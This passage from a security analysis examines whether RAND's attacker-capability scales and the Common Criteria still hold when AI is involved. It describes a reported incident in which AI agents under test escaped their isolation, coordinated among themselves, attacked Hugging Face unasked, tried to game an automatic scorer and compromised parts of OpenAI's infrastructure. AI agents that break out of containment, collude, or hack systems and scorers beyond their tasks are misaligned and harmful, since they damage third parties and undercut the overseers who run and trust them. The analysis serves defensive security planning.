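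RAND's security levels could be revised within the existing framework. RAND states that its scores show only "current feasibility", which may change substantially. If experts scored the 38 methods again for attackers with a good AI model, and a method became feasible for a weaker class of attacker, a lower security level would need to include the defences against it. Similarly, for products assembled from separately evaluated parts, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board already tells evaluators to reassess a part's old vulnerabilities if new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

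### Insiders, buildings and intelligence services

Much of RAND's scale doesn't depend on how fast anyone can find a software flaw. Insiders, whom the experts agreed were a significant risk, are dangerous because of the access their jobs give them. RAND groups them with criminal organisations in OC3 because defending against the two takes a similar investment, not because they have similar skills.

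A model can help plan a physical attack such as a burglary, but someone still has to enter the building. People also have to do much of the human intelligence work, such as bribing or blackmailing employees or placing a spy among job applicants. OC4 and OC5 attackers can also intercept communications and operate with legal cover, which a subscription to a model doesn't provide. RAND's description of OC4 mentions 100 people from "a variety of relevant professions", and a model can replace many of the hackers among them but few of the others.

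Some defences remain effective for similar reasons. Model weights can take up terabytes, and RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. At one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte takes about 12 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than three years, however skilled the attacker is. The experts disagreed about this measure, and some thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. It also does little to protect ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can reveal an important training method in a short conversation.

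Headcount was never a good guide at the bottom of the scale. The experts in the 2026 report thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit misconfigured systems, exposed passwords and risks from former employees. These attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so a laboratory can prevent many of them without knowing how skilled the attacker is.

### Attackers that nobody sent

Both scales also assume that an attacker wants something and will go to a certain amount of trouble to get it. The Common Criteria include motivation in the definition of attack potential but give it no points. RAND includes it in the feasibility scores, which reflect whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks of an attack if it were necessary to steal the weights.

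In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no one had asked them to. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

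A human attacker would hardly have thought this prize worth the effort. It was worth even less than the agents believed, because they already had a way to cheat that would have worked. They expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not turned on such a check. An analyst listing the criminals or states that might want to attack Hugging Face would not have included these agents.

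The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the others. The risk of getting caught deters human insiders partly because they usually have a career or freedom to lose. It is unclear what would deter an agent that will sacrifice its own result.

The incident is also hard to measure in RAND's terms. Most of the attack took place within about a day. If all 700 agents had worked for 24 hours, they would have put in 16,800 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. That is more than OC3's ten professionals could do in half a year, but less than a tenth of what OC4's hundred people could do in a year. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. METR found that the agents sometimes coordinated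 badly, but it thinks they achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. The number of agents may therefore still matter, although defenders can no longer use team size to estimate how many people they face.

OpenAI was paying for the computing the agents used. METR also used about $400,000 worth of AI credits from OpenAI to investigate the agents, which is 40 times the entire budget of an OC2 attacker.

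The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but insiders at OpenAI, whose computers they were running on. OpenAI has said that agents went on to compromise parts of its own infrastructure, but METR did not investigate this. RAND's insider has access but far fewer resources and less expertise than its criminal group, which starts with no access. Many capable agents inside a laboratory can have the insider's access and the criminal group's resources and expertise. For SL3, RAND partly anticipates this by advising laboratories to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. Background checks and training for employees won't help much against agents, but limits on what each account can reach should still help.

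### How much does one incident show?

The Hugging Face case is a weak basis for broad conclusions. The agents were taking a test that told them to hack, and the impossible tasks gave them a reason to cheat. One of the main models was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. METR examined only about a week of activity, couldn't run experiments on that model, and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, though METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from omissions it notes.

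The incident provides even less evidence about certified products, because Hugging Face is an online service, not a fixed version of a product that a laboratory has evaluated. Leaving motivation out of the Common Criteria points is also an advantage here, since a firewall attack that scores 16 points keeps that score even if an AI agent might try it unasked.

Motivation matters more when a buyer chooses a level. A buyer may accept a product at AVA_VAN.2 because it guards nothing that a skilled attacker would want. This reasoning is weaker if AI agents attack systems that merely seem useful for some other task, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often this will happen.

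The assumptions in a security target may need attention sooner. If a certificate assumes that a product's administrators are trustworthy, and a company gives an AI agent an administrator's account, the agent can misuse the product without breaking any of its protections. The evaluators would have had no reason to score that attack.
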